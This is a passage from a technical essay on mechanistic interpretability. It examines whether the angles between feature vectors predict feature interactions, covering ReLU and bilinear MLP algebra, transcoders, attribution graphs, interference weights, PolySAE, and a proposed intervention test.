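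A direct test would compare pairs of features with similar co-occurrence and similar contexts, to see whether pairs with larger interaction terms have smaller angles. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Prieto and colleagues make this comparison in a language model. Their results explain why angles often reflect meaning, and in the city network also function. They do not show how much an angle can tell us about whether a network uses two features together, once we know which features occur in similar contexts.

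## What must be known besides the angles

For a single layer, the weights and the input together determine whether two features interact. Take a ReLU neuron with read vector r. Feature A, when present, adds α = r·v_A to the neuron's input, and feature B adds β = r·v_B. Let z be the rest of the input, including the bias. The interaction term of the neuron's output is

ReLU(z + α + β) − ReLU(z + α) − ReLU(z + β) + ReLU(z)

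Multiplying this by each neuron's output weight and summing over all neurons gives the interaction in the layer's output. The angle between v_A and v_B does not appear in the formula.

### One neuron in different contexts

If α and β are both 1, the interaction depends only on z:

| z | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
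| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The same weights and the same angles can therefore give a joint dependency on one text and none on another. Suppose the neuron has a bias of −1 and a third input feature, "the text is a children's story", which adds 1 when present. In most texts only the bias applies, and the neuron computes French AND dog. In a children's story the third feature cancels the bias, so the neuron computes the sum of French and dog, and the effect of French no longer depends on dog.

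The XOR circuit for two features changes in the same way. It outputs ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 1), where p = a + b. If another feature adds 1 to the input of both neurons, the output becomes (p + 1) − 2p = 1 − a − b, which has no interaction between a and b.

The area under a plot of the interaction against z is always αβ. The average interaction is therefore large only if both features reach the neuron and z often falls in the range where they can switch it on or off. To calculate that average, a researcher who knows all the weights also needs to know which inputs the network receives. For example, if α = β = 1 and z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.37 when z is centred on −1 but less than 0.001 when it is centred on 3.

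### Bilinear layers

A bilinear MLP removes this dependence on context. Each of its neurons takes two linear readings of the activation vector and multiplies them. Suppose A adds α to the first reading and α′ to the second, B adds β and β′, and everything else adds z and z′. With both features present, the neuron's output is (z + α + β)(z′ + α′ + β′). Subtracting the outputs for A alone and B alone, and adding zz′ for neither, leaves

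αβ′ + α′β

All terms with z or z′ cancel, so the interaction is the same on every input, and the weights and concept vectors are enough to calculate it. Biases only change z and z′, so they don't affect the interaction. The effect of A by itself still depends on the context, because it includes αz′ + α′z.

The gated MLPs in many current language models fall between the two cases. They pass one reading through a nonlinear function σ before multiplying it by the other. If A adds α only to the plain reading z, and B adds β′ only to the other reading z′, the interaction is α·[σ(z′ + β′) − σ(z′)], which depends on z′ but not on z.

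For any direction in a bilinear layer's output, one can collect the weights of all the neurons in a symmetric matrix Q. Without biases, the output in that direction is hᵀQh, and the interaction between A and B is 2·v_AᵀQv_B. Angles would be enough only if Q were a multiple of the identity matrix, because only then is the interaction between every pair of unit vectors proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. But the output in that direction would then be proportional to the squared length of h, so it would depend on which features are present only through their effect on that length.

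Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained such layers on text and on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They analysed each Q through its eigenvectors eᵢ, the perpendicular directions in which Q multiplies a vector by a number λᵢ, its eigenvalue. The output is the sum of the terms λᵢ(eᵢ·h)², and usually only a few eigenvalues are large. In the image models, the main eigenvectors for a digit resembled its strokes or its overall shape. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to design, without running the model, patterns that made it misclassify images when added to them. This is good evidence that they had found something the model uses from the weights alone.

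Pearce and colleagues' clearest example from language is a circuit in a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories. Its output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes words such as "good" more likely. The strongest interactions for this feature are between features for negation and features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect without the other, so together they behave like an AND gate. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest, and the terms for these two alone have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this circuit by hand.

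This circuit also illustrates how perpendicular directions can interact. Suppose the two eigenvalues were exactly λ and −λ and all the others were zero. A feature's own term, v_AᵀQv_A, is then zero only if v_A has components of equal size along the two eigenvectors. In the plane of these eigenvectors, such a feature lies on one of the two diagonals. Two features on the same diagonal have no interaction, while two features on different diagonals, which are at right angles, do interact. (The full concept vectors may form a different angle, because they also have components outside this plane.)

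In three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. But the approximation depended heavily on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that supplied the features. Training one SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error changed by only about 10%. A poor estimate of the features can therefore hide how they interact, even when the weights are known exactly.

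The bilinear models performed only slightly worse in these experiments. On the children's stories, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated MLP, after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same further training without the conversion.

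The exact formula covers only one layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies quantities that are already products, so the interactions in its output depend on context. Normalisation and attention have the same effect, and models with bilinear MLPs still have both.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Most existing models don't have bilinear MLPs, so researchers replace the MLPs they have with an approximation that is easier to analyse. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use transcoders for this. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation vector. Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which writes to it. Along the direct path through the residual stream, an earlier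 feature contributes

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

to the input of a later one. The first factor depends on the text, but the second is fixed once the transcoders are trained.

SAEs before and after an ordinary MLP don't provide a fixed factor for how much an earlier feature affects a later one, because that effect varies with the input. Activation patching has a similar limitation. A patch on one text can show that a later feature depends on a feature for Polish surnames, but not whether an English surname would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname has no effect in some other texts.

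Dunefsky and colleagues tested their method by trying to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small detected without seeing any of the text that activated it. Its connections led back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets. From this they guessed that it detected semicolons between citations in brackets, and the text confirmed this.

The contributions of two earlier features correspond to α and β in the neuron formula, and the rest of the later feature's input corresponds to z. A transcoder provides the quantities needed to calculate an interaction, but the connections alone are not enough because z varies with the text.

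Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied a version of this method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller model with 18 layers. In their version, each feature can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributes to the others and to the output. To make the contributions add up exactly, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. All these quantities and the activations change with the prompt, so a strong connection in one graph may be weak or absent in another.

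Holding attention fixed can also hide a joint dependency. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". A model can predict "Sally" with an attention head that attends to the word after the first "Aunt". This prediction depends on both the repeated "Aunt" and the earlier "Sally", but the graph traces it only to "Sally" because the graph treats where the head attends as fixed.

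Attribution graphs are more informative about combinations inside MLPs. On the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Both led to a feature for the pair "6 and 9", which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the intermediate feature is necessary because a feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 after a single nonlinear step must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, for the same reason that a single neuron can't compute XOR. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 36 + 59 with 98 instead of 95.

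Such interventions are essential because the transcoder may reach the same result as the model through a different computation. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more in later layers.

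The end point of a graph can be a probe's score instead of the next word, as in the study by Palit and colleagues.

### Connections that superposition creates

Superposition makes it difficult to read a model's general structure from the fixed factors between transcoder features, even though these factors don't depend on the prompt and could be tabulated for every pair. When millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, nearly every decoder vector has some overlap with nearly every encoder vector.

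A feature can have very many accidental connections. Suppose its encoder vector and the decoder vectors of ten million other features all have length 1 and point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The typical connection is about 0.03 in absolute value, but the strongest will be about 0.17. If training has also produced a useful connection of 0.1, more than 15,000 accidental ones will be larger in absolute value.

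Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in their 18-layer model, where many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games came from features with no clear relation to games. Some connections linked features that were never active on the same text, so they would matter only if someone activated the earlier feature artificially. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of one example at a time. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these connections.

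One remedy is to multiply each connection by the average product of the two features' activations, divided by the average activation of the later feature. This removes connections between features that are never active together, and many more of the top connections for the game feature then made sense. But some extremely small connections also ranked high, merely because their features were often active together, so the correction brings back the confusion between co-occurrence and joint use. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and the corrected connection is zero even though the dependency is strong.

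Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they considered only features active on simple addition problems. Most of the connections among these features were interpretable, including those from pairs of final digits to the final digit of the sum.

### Interactions fitted to activations

*PolySAE* estimates interactions from a model's activations instead of its weights. It keeps the ordinary SAE encoder but reconstructs an activation vector as

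b + Σ zᵢ·dᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼ·dᵢⱼ + (terms for three features)

where zᵢ is the value of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and dᵢⱼ is a vector added when features i and j are active together. Learning a separate vector for each of more than 100 million pairs would be impractical, so the decoder builds all of them from a small number of shared directions, typically 64. For GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

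The length of dᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features interact in the decoder. In GPT-2 small, this strength has a correlation of only 0.06 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of two features' values in an ordinary SAE. The decoder has therefore learned something other than frequency, but random vectors would also produce a correlation near zero. A language model's ratings of 70,000 pairs are better evidence that the interactions are meaningful. The model rated how well the text matched the combined meaning of the two features, and 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. Interpreting this figure would require the corresponding rate for pairs with weak interactions.

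These terms describe the activations at one layer, not the computation before or after it. If dᵢⱼ estimates δ correctly, some earlier step responded jointly to the two features, but *PolySAE* does not identify that step or show that later layers use the result. The term could also compensate for a feature missing from the dictionary. For example, the product of the "star" and "coffee" features can take the place of a "Starbucks" feature.

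The reconstruction errors provide little evidence that the added terms capture something large that an ordinary decoder misses. The error was lower with them in only three of 12 comparisons across models and SAE types, and higher in seven. Single features do predict labels such as the language of a text more accurately in *PolySAE*, but this is evidence about how it divides up the activations.

The paper also reports a steering experiment as causal evidence for the learned interactions. In 230 of 324 cases, steering raised the intended word, such as "Keystone" for Canada and oil, in GPT-2's ranking of possible next words. But the experiment added dᵢ + dⱼ to the activations without the interaction vector dᵢⱼ, so it shows that the two ordinary directions are useful for steering. Testing the interaction would require adding dᵢⱼ by itself or removing it from activations where both features are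 present.

### A test for one suspected pair

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model combines "the text is in French" with "the text mentions a dog" to predict the word "chien". The quantity to measure is the score of "chien" relative to all alternatives, because probabilities can show an interaction even when the scores simply add. The test then has four steps:

1. Collect texts in which both features are active shortly before "chien" could occur.
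2. Run the model on each text unchanged, then without French, without dogs, and without either.
3. Calculate the interaction term from the four scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for control pairs of features that are active in the same texts, have a similar cosine, and occur together about as often in general.

For example, the score might be −1 with both features, −6 with only French, −7.5 with only dogs and −8 with neither. French adds 6.5 when dogs are present and 2 when they are not, and the interaction is the difference, 4.5.

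The method of removal matters. If feature A has the value a, the researcher should subtract a·v_A from the activation vector. A common alternative is to remove everything along v_A, but this also removes part of B if the two vectors overlap. Take h = v_A + v_B with vectors of length 1, and a later component that only computes r·h. Removing each direction completely, and then both, gives an apparent interaction of

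cos θ · r·(v_A + v_B)

although the component is linear and combines nothing. The test would then produce by itself the relation between angles and interactions that it should be checking for.

The control pairs are necessary because removing any two large vectors will usually produce some interaction, if only through normalisation. They should match the suspected pair in the size of the removed contributions as well as in cosine and co-occurrence, since larger changes tend to produce larger interactions. If French and dogs were no different from 199 control pairs, the probability that they would have the largest interaction by chance would be 1 in 200. If many control pairs interact just as strongly, the effect is not specific to French and dogs, and the researcher should look for a more general cause.

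The researcher can also add the two features to texts that contain neither. An interaction that appears only in this test may come from interference weights that have no effect on ordinary text. Reporting the interaction separately for different kinds of text is useful because z varies, and positive and negative values could cancel in an average.

The researcher can find where the model combines the features by applying the neuron formula, adapted to the type of MLP, at each later layer. This requires recording what French, dogs and everything else contribute to each neuron's input. If a small group of neurons accounts for most of the measured interaction, removing that group's joint response while keeping its separate responses to French and dogs should eliminate most of the 4.5. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and the strongest require an intervention like this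 one and a measured change in behaviour.
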